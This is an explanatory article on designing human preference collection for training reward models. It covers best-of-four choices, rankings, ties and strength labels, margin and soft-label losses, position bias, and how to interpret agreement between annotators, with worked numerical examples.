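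| Email | Reward | Predicted chance of being chosen | Loss if the annotator chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 61% | 0.49 |
| B | 1 | 22% | 1.49 |
| C | 0 | 8% | 2.49 |
| D | 0 | 8% | 2.49 |

If the annotator chooses C, training raises C's reward with a weight of 0.92 (one minus its predicted chance) and lowers the others in proportion to their predicted chances, so A, which the model wrongly favoured, falls most.

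The equation in the paper by Ziegler and colleagues omits the minus sign, presumably by mistake, since minimising the loss as written would lower the reward of whatever annotators chose. A bug in the same project once reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty for drifting from the original model. The policy remained fluent but learned to write sexually explicit text, which annotators were supposed to rate lowest. The researchers were asleep and only found out when training had finished.

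### How often people agree on the best of four

Hired annotators had already judged sets of four texts for two tasks. To measure agreement, the researchers took 100 of these sets from each task and had two members of their own team judge each set. People chose the happiest continuation of a story in the sentiment task and the best summary of a Reddit post in the summarization task.

| Who made the two choices | Sentiment | Summaries |
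|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |
| A researcher and a hired annotator | 44% | 38% |
| Two hired annotators | 38% | 46% |
| Random choices | 25% | 25% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text puts the agreement between researchers and hired annotators at 38% and 46%, but the appendix puts it at 44% and 38%, so one of the two must be mislabelled. Either way, the hired annotators agreed with others much less often than the researchers agreed among themselves.

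If people use all four options equally often, correcting for chance turns the researchers' 61% agreement into an alpha of about 0.48, close to the 0.45 for InstructGPT's annotators on pairs. But the same calculation turns 38% into only 0.17 and 46% into 0.28.

Even careful annotators could have produced these low agreement figures. All four texts usually came from the same model and had different faults, so the annotator had to decide which fault mattered least. If two texts are equally good and the other two are bad, two annotators who both recognise this will still pick the same best text only half the time. Ziegler and colleagues say that this ambiguity also made careless annotators harder to detect. They suggest asking people to describe what is wrong with a text instead, since two people who disagree about its worst fault may still agree that both faults are real.

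### When similar candidates split the vote

Near-identical candidates cause a worse problem than low agreement, because they can make the reward model learn the wrong order. Suppose 60% of annotators want a polite email to the landlord and 40% want a blunt one. In a pairwise comparison, the polite email wins by 60 to 40. Now suppose annotators choose the best of three emails, and two of them are polite and almost the same. People who want a polite email divide evenly between those two:

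| Email | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Polite, first version | 30% |
| Polite, second version | 30% |
| Blunt | 40% |

The softmax loss is lowest when the blunt email's reward is ln(40/30) = 0.29 higher than each polite one's. The reward model then predicts that the blunt email would beat a polite one 57% of the time, but it would win only 40% of the time. Breaking each choice into pairs doesn't help, because the records would still contain 40 wins for the blunt email over the first polite one and only 30 the other way.

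The error comes from an assumption called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which means that adding a third option shouldn't change how often people choose the first option relative to the second. This is reasonable when each candidate appeals for its own reasons, but not when one nearly duplicates another. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) demonstrate the problem with answers to questions such as whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 gave short answers and GPT-4 gave more informative ones, which the researchers assumed a large majority of annotators would prefer. A reward model trained on pairs correctly favoured GPT-4's answers. But when each set contained three answers from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5, the reward model favoured GPT-3.5's. If the votes for GPT-4 are split equally among its three answers, this happens whenever fewer than 75% of people prefer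 GPT-4's answers.

Developers can reduce the problem by removing near-duplicates before annotators see them, or by returning to pairwise comparisons. They can check for it using *independence of clones*, an idea from voting theory. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) adapts the idea to require that adding copies of existing responses not change any of the learned rewards. This is stricter than the voting version, which requires only that the winner stay the same. A developer could add duplicates to some sets in a pilot, train with and without them, and see whether the rewards change.

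### Ranking every candidate

Annotators can also rank all the candidates. For InstructGPT, they ranked 4 to 9 responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so 4 responses give 6 pairs and 9 give 36. Ranking also avoids the split vote, because everyone who wants a polite email places both polite versions above the blunt one.

But the pairs from one ranking overlap. If an annotator ranks nine responses, each one appears in eight pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model could adjust to the same response up to eight times in a single pass through the data. It *overfitted*, meaning it learned details of the training texts that didn't help it predict choices about new ones. Training on the data for more than one pass tended to have the same effect.

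Their solution was to keep all the pairs from one prompt together. The network calculates a reward for each response once and uses those rewards in every pair. It then makes one adjustment based on the average loss:

loss for one prompt = average of −log σ(r(higher) − r(lower)) over its K(K − 1)/2 pairs

This stopped the overfitting and made the reward model much better at predicting choices in new data. It also saved computing time, because the network processed each of the 9 responses once instead of again for each of the 36 pairs. Averaging the losses matters too, because if the developer added them up instead, a prompt with nine responses would count about six times as much as one with four.

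Suppose an annotator ranks the earlier emails A, B, C, D, and their rewards are still 2, 1, 0 and 0:

| Pairs | Difference in reward | Loss for each pair |
|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C, B over D | 1 | 0.31 |
| A over C, A over D | 2 | 0.13 |
| C over D | 0 | 0.69 |

The average loss is 0.31. The largest loss comes from C and D, which the reward model can't yet tell apart. Choosing A as the best of four wouldn't show which of C and D is better, because it gives only three of the six comparisons (A over B, A over C and A over D).

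### What each format costs

Counting pairs exaggerates the value of rankings, because the pairs aren't independent. Once someone has put A above B and B above C, A must be above C. A fairer measure is the number of *bits*, where one bit is the most that a single yes-or-no answer can provide. A best-of-four choice has 4 possible results, so it provides at most 2 bits. A ranking of four has 24, so it provides at most about 4.6 bits. Both formats provide less when some results are more likely than others, but these limits show how they compare.

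The value of extra candidates also depends on prompt length. Ziegler and colleagues used Reddit posts of up to 500 tokens and summaries of up to 75, so an annotator reads at most 800 tokens to compare four candidates and 650 to compare two. In Meta's chat data, prompts averaged 31 tokens and answers 234, so an annotator would read an average of 967 tokens for four candidates and 499 for two.

| Format | Pairs ordered | Bits at most | Tokens read per bit, summaries | Tokens read per bit, chat |
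|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | 1 | 1 | 650 | 499 |
| Best of four | 3 | 2 | 400 | 484 |
| Ranking of four | 6 | 4.6 | 174 | 211 |

For long posts with short summaries, choosing the best of four is a clear improvement on pairs. For chat answers it saves almost nothing, because most of the reading is in the answers. (Later turns of a conversation are somewhere in between, since the annotator also has to read the earlier ones.)

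Rankings look best in both columns of the table, which counts only reading. Sorting four answers can require five decisions, and sorting nine can require at least 19, while the annotator tries to remember more than 2,000 tokens. Tired annotators will probably still notice the best and worst answers but order the middle ones carelessly. A single mistake also affects more pairs in a ranking. If an annotator misses a false claim and puts the worst of four answers first, three of the six pairs are wrong.

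A compromise is to ask annotators for the best and worst of four responses. This gives five of the six pairs and leaves out only the order of the middle two, which is often the hardest to judge. For chat, pairs are a sensible default, especially if the developer has plenty of prompts, because choices about unrelated prompts give more varied evidence than several choices about the same prompt. Rankings are better suited to prompts that are scarce or take a long time to read. A pilot can show how many candidates people can handle. If annotators agree about the top and bottom of a ranking but order the middle almost at random, the developer should show fewer candidates.

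### The screen and the order of candidates

Early annotators at Anthropic saw a conversation followed by two possible replies, and could add notes or rate the conversation as a whole. ChatGPT has sometimes shown ordinary users two answers and asked which they prefer. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, annotators also had to justify each choice in one or two sentences, which takes longer but helps the developer notice misunderstandings.

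Lambert calls interface design more of an art than a science, because researchers have hardly studied how small changes affect people's choices. He notes that users may think a reasoning model is less intelligent if it answers too quickly. An annotator who watches two answers appear at different speeds could therefore judge the speed. It seems safest to show finished candidates together, in the same font and column width, without the models' names. The prompt and the priority rule should stay visible, since annotators are more likely to forget them if they have to scroll.

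The software should also randomise which candidate comes first. In the data that Wang and colleagues collected, the share of annotators preferring the second response was 5.1 percentage points higher than the share preferring the first. They suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that annotators may have favoured whatever they read last. With random ordering, the better model can't keep appearing in the same place, so any remaining preference for one position must come from the position itself.

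The order of the responses seems to have a fairly small effect on people's choices. For *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of how people and language models judge answers in several languages, researchers repeated 10% of the comparisons with the order reversed, and people chose the same answer more than 90% of the time on average. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people preferred the second of two responses almost exactly half the time, while the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred the second more than 60% of the time.

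Randomising which side each response appears on takes almost no effort. It protects the data from individual annotators who favour one side, which is the reason *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (2023) gives for it. If an annotator always clicks on the left-hand response and the newer model's answers always appear on the left, those choices will look like strong support for the newer model. With random positions, the same clicks only add noise. They still waste money and weaken the data, so the developer should store the displayed order with each choice and look for annotators who nearly always pick the same side.

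When several people judge the same candidates, each should see them in a separate random order. Otherwise, any advantage of the first or last position will favor the same candidate every time, and a majority vote won't remove it. This matters more with four candidates than with two, because four rarely fit side by side and the last may be off the screen when the annotator starts reading.

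## Recording ties and the strength of a preference

Suppose an annotator compares two pairs of emails to the landlord. In the first pair, email A asks for a repair date, while email B threatens legal action that the user never mentioned. In the second pair, the emails differ only in ending with "Kind regards" or "Best wishes". The annotator chooses A both times, but with a strong preference in the first pair and almost none in the second. If the software stores only the letter, this difference is lost.

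With many annotators per pair, the votes would show whether A is slightly or much better. Most pairs get only one judgement, though, so asking how much better A is can recover some of that information with little extra effort. Even a large vote doesn't show how strongly each person feels. Kagrecha and colleagues imagine an abortion policy and a traffic policy that each win 60% approval. A finer scale might show people at the extremes on abortion and near the middle on traffic. Similarly, if 60% of annotators prefer email A, the vote doesn't show whether the other 40% hardly care or find A unacceptable.

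### Scales with and without a tie

Meta's annotators had to choose one of two responses and then say whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which also has no middle option, according to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes a longer form for comparing finished models. Annotators score each response from 1 (flawed) to 5 (perfect), can label common kinds of failure, and then state a preference on a five-point scale that includes a tie.

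| Form | Options | If the candidates look equal |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, training data | Four degrees for each response | Pick one, then mark the choice as negligible or unsure |
| Anthropic, early training data | Eight points, four for each response | Lean towards one |
| Cohere, evaluation | Much better or slightly better for each response, or a tie | Declare a tie |

Cohere counted a tie as half a win, so 40 wins, 20 ties and 40 losses would give a win rate of 50%. Cohere's strength labels didn't change how its models ranked, but they helped annotators feel confident about their answers. Meta also allowed ties when it evaluated finished models, using a seven-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. It may have done so because a tie is a useful result in an evaluation, whereas the usual training loss requires a winner.

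Forcing a choice makes annotators look for small differences. If they find none and choose at random, the errors roughly cancel out over many pairs, but if they fall back on a habit, such as choosing the longer response, the reward model learns that habit.

A tie option prevents this but lets annotators avoid difficult choices. Among the painting experts that Zhao and colleagues studied, the share of ties ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and experts who declared more ties tended to agree less with the consensus. The researchers suspect that these experts declared ties despite real differences in quality. The instructions for *Aya Model* (2024), a multilingual language model, tell annotators to use ties sparingly. They also replace the single tie with "both good" and "both bad", so the developer can tell when every candidate failed.

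Meta's lowest option, "negligibly better / unsure", combines two different answers: that the responses are almost equally good, and that the annotator can't tell which is better. Suppose two responses disagree about whether a tenant can legally stop paying rent. The difference matters a great deal, but an annotator who doesn't know the law can only choose the same label they would give two emails that differ only in ending with "Kind regards" or "Best wishes". Asking annotators separately how confident they are would distinguish these cases.

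### How reliable weak preferences are

Touvron and colleagues report how often each of Meta's reward models predicted the annotators' choices on its own objective:

| Annotator's label | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the helpfulness model had learned very little about predicting the weakest choices. Suppose some of those choices were random and the rest were as predictable as the "significantly better" ones. Then only (54.7 − 50) / (80.7 − 50), or about 15%, of the weakest choices would be real preferences. That estimate is probably too low, because a preference can be real but too subtle for the reward model to predict. Touvron and colleagues also say that annotators agreed with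 one another more on pairs with clearer differences.

Asking the same person twice is a more direct test. When the ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their comparisons after three days, they were more consistent where their first preference had been strong:

| First answer | Preferred the same response again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
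| Both | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The responses answered questions from the participants' own ChatGPT histories, and the researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences. Even so, people changed their answer on about a quarter of the pairs where they had first said "much better". (Some may have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other response.)

This is a very small study. If four more of the 29 "slightly better" choices had stayed the same, the gap would almost have disappeared. The 15-point gap has a margin of error of about 22 points, even if we ignore that each person supplied several judgements. The result fits Meta's much larger dataset, but we can't use it to estimate precisely how unreliable weak preferences are.

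The agreement rate gives a rough idea of whether "slightly better" choices are worth keeping. If a person's choice matches their settled preference with probability p, two independent choices match with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 73.9% for "much better" choices corresponds to a p of about 85%, and 58.6% for "slightly better" choices to about 71%. By the (2p − 1)² rule for a pilot, a "slightly better" choice would be worth a bit more than a third of a "much better" one, which would make it informative enough to keep.

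### Ignoring or filtering by strength

Developers often collect strength labels and then ignore them in training. Anthropic used them only to filter the data, removing comparisons labelled with the weakest available preference and giving the rest equal weight. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* uses a stricter filter, which kept 291 clear preferences out of 821 judgements.

Filtering out weak preferences removes noise, but it can also change what the reward model learns. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators slightly prefer a polite email and 40 strongly prefer a blunt one. Keeping only the strong preferences leaves 40 votes for the blunt email and none for the polite one.

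Discarding pairs with weak preferences also does more harm as the policy improves. In Meta's data, weak preferences became much more common over time because annotators were increasingly choosing between two good answers. Discarding those pairs would remove much of the evidence about the latest model's answers.

### Adding a margin

Touvron and colleagues used strength to change the loss instead:

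loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

The margin, m, is larger for stronger preferences. They tried two sets of values:

| Label | Small margin | Large margin |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the annotator calls email A "significantly better" than the email with the legal threat, and the reward model gives the two emails rewards of 1.5 and 0.5, a difference of 1.

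| Margin | Difference minus margin | Loss | Force pushing the rewards apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Small (m = 1) | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Large (m = 3) | −2 | 2.13 | 0.88 |

Without a margin, the loss on this pair is fairly low. With the large margin, A's score would have to be 4 higher than B's for the loss to fall to 0.31. If the annotator had chosen "negligibly better / unsure", the loss would be the same in all three versions.

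Meta tested the margins on its helpfulness reward model. The table shows how often each version predicted the annotator's choice:

| Label | No margin | Small margin | Large margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

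The overall gain is half a percentage point at most. The large margin helped most with clear preferences, and accuracy on the weakest ones fell slightly. Touvron and colleagues don't give margins of error. Meta held out 1,000 test pairs from each of 14 batches, so the margin of error on any single overall figure is at least 0.8 points. Testing the versions on the same pairs makes the comparison more precise than that, but the evidence for an overall improvement is still weak.

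As a side effect, the margins also split rewards into a high group and a low group, more sharply with the large margin. Touvron and colleagues warn that this could affect later reinforcement learning, because the algorithms can be sensitive to how rewards are distributed. A developer who uses margins should therefore check the trained policy as well as the reward model's accuracy.

### Weights and soft labels

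Another option is to multiply the ordinary loss by a weight. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe NVIDIA's version, which uses weights of 1, 2 and 3. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tests weights of 1, 3 and 10, depending on how much the two responses differ in quality.

Weights let a minority with strong preferences outvote a majority with mild ones. In the example with 60 mild and 40 strong preferences, equal votes put the polite email ahead by ln(60/40) = 0.41. Weights of 1 and 3 change the vote to 60 against 120 and put the blunt email ahead by 0.69. This could be right if the polite email seriously fails those 40 people, but the developer should choose it deliberately.

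Developers can also turn strength into a *soft label*, the probability that the reward model should assign to the annotator's choice. Afsharrad and colleagues cite one set of values that runs from 95% for the strongest preference to 65% for the weakest. The loss is then lowest at a reward difference of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for the strongest preference and 0.62 for the weakest, so a single record stops pushing the two rewards apart once they reach that difference. Cohere derived some of its reward model's soft labels from the strength of human preferences.

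Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers have to pick these numbers by hand, and pick them again whenever the scale changes. They also point out that the formulas aren't based on a model of how people choose strength labels. For example, with the large margin, if two emails have equal rewards, σ(−3) gives each only a 5% chance of being significantly better, and the formula doesn't specify how the other 90% is divided among the remaining labels.

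### What to do with ties

The simplest treatment of a tie is to drop it. Cohere did this for some of its training data, where annotators scored two responses to the same prompt and the company turned unequal scores into preference pairs. (If the better response fell short of the top score, the annotator rewrote it, which provided another candidate.)

A developer can also split a tie, counting it as half a vote for each response:

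loss for a tie = −½ log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − ½ log σ(r(B) − r(A))

With a target of 50% for a tied pair, the loss is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal and 1.13 when they differ by 2, so training pulls the rewards together. Cohere used this target for tied pairs in its most trusted data.

Dropping ties gives a larger learned gap between two responses than splitting the ties evenly, and makes annotators look more decided than they were. Suppose 45 annotators prefer A, 25 prefer B and 30 declare a tie. Dropping the ties gives a gap of ln(45/25) = 0.59, while splitting them gives ln(60/40) = 0.41.

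Afsharrad and colleagues model ties and strength together with *ordinal regression*, a standard method for answers that come in a fixed order. It divides the line of possible reward differences into bands, one for each answer, with the tie in the middle. Training learns the boundaries between the bands along with the rewards. For example, suppose the boundaries are −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2. The chance that an annotator's answer falls at or below a boundary is σ(boundary − difference), and subtracting neighbouring values gives the chance of each answer:

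| r(A) − r(B) | B much better | B slightly better | Tie | A slightly better | A much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 26% | 24% | 26% | 12% |
| 1 | 5% | 13% | 20% | 35% | 27% |
| 3 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 19% | 73% |

The loss is the negative log probability of the recorded answer. If the difference is 3, the loss is −log 0.05, or about 3, for a tie and 0.3 for "A much better".

In the reported experiments, the method matched or beat the hand-picked formulas on several benchmarks. It also predicted the strength label to within one level about 85% of the time. That measure is lenient, because on a five-point scale, always predicting "tie" would be within one level of every label except the two "much better" ones. The method also needs a penalty on large rewards and boundaries, which can otherwise grow without limit if the model sorts every training example correctly.

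### Do strength labels bring back the problems of scores?

Developers chose comparisons partly because annotators use scales differently, but a strength label is also a small scale and has the same problem. One annotator may call every clear win "much better", while another uses that label only when the other response is very bad. If the developer weights strong preferences three times as much, the first annotator gets more influence just because they use the label more often.

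Misused strength labels are easier to recover from than misused scores, which come with no separate choice between responses. A misused strength label doesn't change which response the annotator chose, so the developer can ignore the strengths and still have ordinary comparisons.

Zhao and colleagues' experts differed less in how often they declared ties than in how often they gave extreme scores. But when comparing paintings, they could only choose one or declare a tie, so this doesn't show that they would have used "much better" consistently.

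Developers can also correct for differences in how often annotators choose "much better". Suppose those judgements have a weight of 3 and all others have a weight of 1. An annotator who chooses "much better" 60% of the time has an average weight of 2.2, while one who chooses it 10% of the time has an average of 1.2. Dividing each person's weights by their own average gives them equal average influence per judgement. As with standardised scores, this is fair only if they received similar pairs.

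Kagrecha and colleagues provide some evidence that finer answers are worth the extra effort. On an 11-point scale, their trained network needed 54% fewer people than simple averaging did, a larger reduction than on a five-point scale. They also cite studies of learning from human feedback in which finer scales needed fewer questions or produced better rewards than two-way choices. But their data didn't include comparisons between responses, so a developer should still test strength labels in a pilot.

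### Asking for reasons

A strength label doesn't record why the annotator preferred one response. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had 16 annotators choose between two research reports and write down the main factor in their choice, such as one report contradicting itself. They could also rate their confidence as low, medium or high. The researchers used these ratings only to find low-confidence pairs that needed judging again, so they didn't have to decide how much a confident answer should count in training.

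*Multi-Agent Synergy-Driven Iterative Visual Narrative Synthesis* (2025) describes a more detailed form for slide presentations. Professionals gave separate preferences for content, coherence and design, wrote one to three sentences about each, and chose up to three reasons, such as clearer transitions, from a list. A list makes reasons easy to count, and free text can reveal problems the developer didn't think to list.

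Reasons also help developers check strength labels. If someone marks a landlord email "much better" because it has a friendlier greeting, they may have misunderstood the scale. If they write that the other email mentions a phone call that never happened, the label makes sense. A developer on a tight budget could require reasons only for "much better" choices and a random sample of the rest.

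## Measuring and handling disagreement

When only one person judges each pair, a developer can't tell whether a surprising choice is a mistake, an unusual preference or a guess. Finding out takes some duplicated work. Suppose a company wants judgements of 10,000 pairs from 20 annotators, who judge 500 pairs each. It could keep using three checks from its pilot:

| Check | What annotators do | Extra judgements |
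|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Two more people judge 1,000 of the pairs, chosen at random | 2,000 |
| Repeats | Each annotator judges 50 of their own pairs again several days later, with the candidates in swapped positions | 1,000 |
| Known answers | Each annotator judges 25 pairs in which one candidate contains a planted error or ignores an instruction | 500 |

These checks add 35% to the number of judgements, and each has a limitation. A person who always picks the longer response will pass the repeats, a careful person with unusual taste will do badly on the overlap, and planted errors catch only people who miss obvious faults.

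The company should break the results down by task and by annotator, because an overall average doesn't show the cause of disagreement. If annotators agree about emails but disagree about legal questions, the guidelines may be unclear or the questions may need a lawyer. If one person disagrees with everybody else only about code, they probably shouldn't judge code. But figures for individuals are rough. With 50 repeats, a self-agreement rate of 80% has a margin of error of 11 points, so the company should combine several batches before it dismisses anyone.

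### Published agreement rates

Many developers don't publish figures on annotator agreement. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers that found no agreement figures in most of them. Some of the most detailed figures come from OpenAI's study of Reddit summaries, *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (Stiennon and colleagues, 2020), as reported in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023).

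| Data | Who was compared | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Training annotators with one another | Ranking of 4–9 | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT | Annotators who produced no training data, with one another | Ranking of 4–9 | 77.3% |
| Reddit summaries | Annotators with one another | 2 | 72% |
| Reddit summaries | Researchers, hardest pairs | 2 | about 65% |
| Reddit summaries | Researchers, easiest pairs | 2 | about 80% |
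| Reddit summaries | Researchers after discussion | 2 | about 95% |
| Anthropic (Bai and colleagues) | Researchers with annotators | 2 | about 63% |
| Alpaca responses (Bansal and colleagues) | One annotator with the majority of three others | 2 and a tie | 62.7% |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | The three most similar judgements of each pair | 6 | weighted kappa 0.890 |

Agreement rates are a poor basis for ranking these projects, because a developer could raise its rate just by showing annotators pairs that differ more in quality. The researchers who judged Reddit summaries agreed about 65% of the time when the same model wrote both summaries, and about 80% when a weaker model wrote one and a person wrote the other. That 15-point difference is as wide as the gap between InstructGPT's second group and Anthropic.

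Having more options also makes guesses less likely to agree, as in Ziegler and colleagues' best-of-four choices. The half points for ties raise Bansal and colleagues' figure. NVIDIA's figure is a weighted kappa rather than a percentage. Like Krippendorff's alpha, weighted kappa corrects for chance and treats a large difference as worse than a small one. NVIDIA also calculated it after removing outlying judgements and contested pairs, so it describes the cleaned data rather than how often annotators originally agreed.

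### From agreement to accuracy

It is tempting to read 72.6% agreement as 72.6% accuracy. But if every pair has a right answer, and annotators err independently and equally often, two people agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Here p is the chance that one annotator is right. Setting the agreement to 0.726 gives p = 0.84, so each annotator is right about 84% of the time. A majority of three is right when at least two of them are:

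p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.93

On these assumptions, two extra judgements per pair remove more than half of the errors. The calculation also assumes that every pair is equally hard, however. Suppose instead that 45% of pairs are so obvious that everyone gets them right, and on the other 55% annotators can only toss a coin. The agreement rate is the same, but a majority vote no longer helps:

| | All pairs equally hard | Obvious pairs and coin tosses |
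|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two annotators | 73% | 73% |
| One annotator is right | 84% | 73% |
| A majority of three is right | 93% | 73% |
| Three annotators are unanimous | 59% | 59% |
| Four annotators split evenly | 11% | 21% |

Distinguishing the two cases takes at least four votes per pair, because with three, the agreement rate determines the share of unanimous votes. A developer who wants to know whether majority votes will help could give the same few hundred pairs to four people and count the two-to-two splits.

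The summarization data probably lie somewhere between these extremes. Gooding and Mansoor report that taking the most common answer of three annotators raised agreement from 72% to 77%, but they don't say whose answers they compared it with. If all pairs were equally hard, agreement would rise to 78% against one further annotator, very close to the reported figure, or to 86% against another group of three. If all disagreement came from coin tosses, agreement would stay at 72% in both cases.

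Annotators also differ in skill. If one is right 95% of the time, another is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will agree on 72.5% of pairs, but that rate doesn't show which of them needs help. Errors are often not independent, however. If a confidently stated falsehood fools every annotator, they will all choose the wrong response, and collecting more votes won't reveal the mistake.

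### The ceiling on a reward model's measured accuracy

Disagreement also limits how well any reward model can score on a test made of human choices. The best possible model always predicts the more popular response, and it still misses whenever an annotator makes the less popular choice. If annotators come from the same pool and judge independently, and a is their agreement rate, the highest accuracy the model can reach lies between

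a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

If two annotators agree on 72.6% of pairs, the highest accuracy a reward model can reach in predicting an annotator's choices is between 73% and 84%. The limit is 73% if annotators always agree on some pairs and choose at random on the rest, and 84% if all the pairs are equally hard. A model with 72% accuracy could therefore be about 1 point or 12 points below the limit. This calculation doesn't assume that one response is correct, only that each has some chance of being chosen.

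Testing a reward model against the majority of several votes raises the highest accuracy it can reach on pairs where most people lean the same way, but not on pairs where the population is evenly split. Accuracy figures are much easier to interpret if the developer publishes the annotators' agreement rate on the same test pairs.

### Disagreement as error

The 95% in the table is the best evidence that people disagree because they make mistakes. OpenAI's researchers agreed on 65–80% of the pairs of summaries when they worked alone, but on nearly all of them after discussing them. A summary can leave out the main point of a post or get a fact wrong, and someone who overlooked this will usually change their mind when a colleague points it out.

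Agreement after discussion is weaker evidence when annotators can't point to something specific in the responses to settle the question. Jafari and colleagues warn that long discussions can measure conformity instead of independent judgement, since people may defer to whoever is most senior or most stubborn. A developer can test for this by asking annotators to write down why they changed their answer. "I missed the second deadline" suggests that the first answer was a mistake, while "I can see her point about tone" may not. Developers should also keep the final votes private.

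### Disagreement about values or meaning

If disagreement came only from carelessness or ignorance, experts with the same training and instructions should mostly agree. Jafari and colleagues tested this with three psychiatrists, who scored 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists scored eight qualities, such as empathy and potential harm, on a five-point scale with a written description of every level. They first spent 90 minutes practising and discussing their differences.

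The raters still agreed poorly, and only about 27% of the variation in scores reflected differences between the responses. They disagreed more on responses about suicide, where scores deviated by an average of 0.60 points, than on those about ADHD, where the average was 0.46.

In interviews, the psychiatrists explained their scores with different ideas of good care. One asked first whether a response could hurt someone. Another worried that a safe but cold reply would make the person close the chat and not try again. The third cared most about cultural context, and gave high marks for stating the chatbot's limits only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. That psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 for this. The first psychiatrist was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

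The interviews are more convincing than some of the statistics. For example, Jafari and colleagues report an alpha of −0.203 for stating limits, and interpret it as one psychiatrist scoring high when the others scored low. But a difference in strictness alone can make alpha negative. If one person gave every response a 4 and another gave every response a 2, alpha would be about −1, even though neither person's scores depended on the response. Jafari and colleagues also note that when the first psychiatrist gave a 4, the third gave a 2 in 96% of cases. Since the third gave a 2 to 92% of all responses, this adds little. Pairwise comparisons would have removed the effect of strictness and might have shown more agreement. Because nobody scored a response twice, the data can't be used to separate lasting differences between the psychiatrists from each psychiatrist's own inconsistency.

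Jafari and colleagues doubt that further discussion would help, because agreement would require someone to give up a defensible clinical philosophy. This seems right for the conflict between safety and warmth. It is less convincing for whether a chatbot must say that it is an AI, because a company can set a rule and annotators can apply it without agreeing with it. Their answers would then be more consistent, but they would reflect the company's view rather than a consensus of psychiatrists.

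Annotators may also disagree because several answers are acceptable. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of when Malaysia became independent. The answer could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. In the study, 20 Malaysians judged three responses to each of 107 prompts about topics such as language, religion and work. Three people judged each prompt, and they could accept any number of responses. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses each won a majority. Chua and colleagues conclude that choosing a single winner discards answers that most people find acceptable.

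The 79% is much weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 625 of 963 responses, or 65%. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, two or more would have won a majority on about 80% of prompts. The result is also close to chance when all three people must accept a response, with at least two responses meeting that standard on 21.5% of prompts, compared with about 18% expected by chance.

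The written explanations are better evidence. For example, on whether a private company should use Malay at work, all three people accepted a practical answer about corporate life, and two also accepted one that explained the tension between national identity and workplace habits. A comparison is still meaningful in this case, because someone can find both answers acceptable and prefer one. A reward model that trains on individual votes doesn't necessarily discard the losing answer, but that information is lost when a developer stores only the winner. Asking whether each answer is acceptable, as well as which is better, would preserve it.

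### Disagreement without a settled preference

People may also disagree because they have no opinion and answer anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study in which Philip Converse found only a weak relationship between people's answers to the same political questions at different times. Survey results also shift considerably when "I don't know" is added as an option. Annotators who must choose between two responses may likewise pick one without having a preference.

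In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators scored prompts for harm from 0 to 100, researchers found three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7% of cases, an annotator's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One annotator scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

Such inconsistency doesn't always cancel out. The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful, on average, than the more consistent half did. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Age, politics and other personal traits explained little of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't have screened these annotators out in advance.

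The limits of the scale may partly explain these results. An annotator who gives every dangerous-sounding prompt the maximum of 100 will look perfectly consistent, while someone who uses the middle of the scale has room to vary. The more consistent group may therefore give higher scores without judging better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators improves a reward model. Their data are also scores, not comparisons, and they accept that people probably have stable preferences when one of two concrete responses is clearly better. Even someone who chooses response A three times out of four has a weak preference worth learning.

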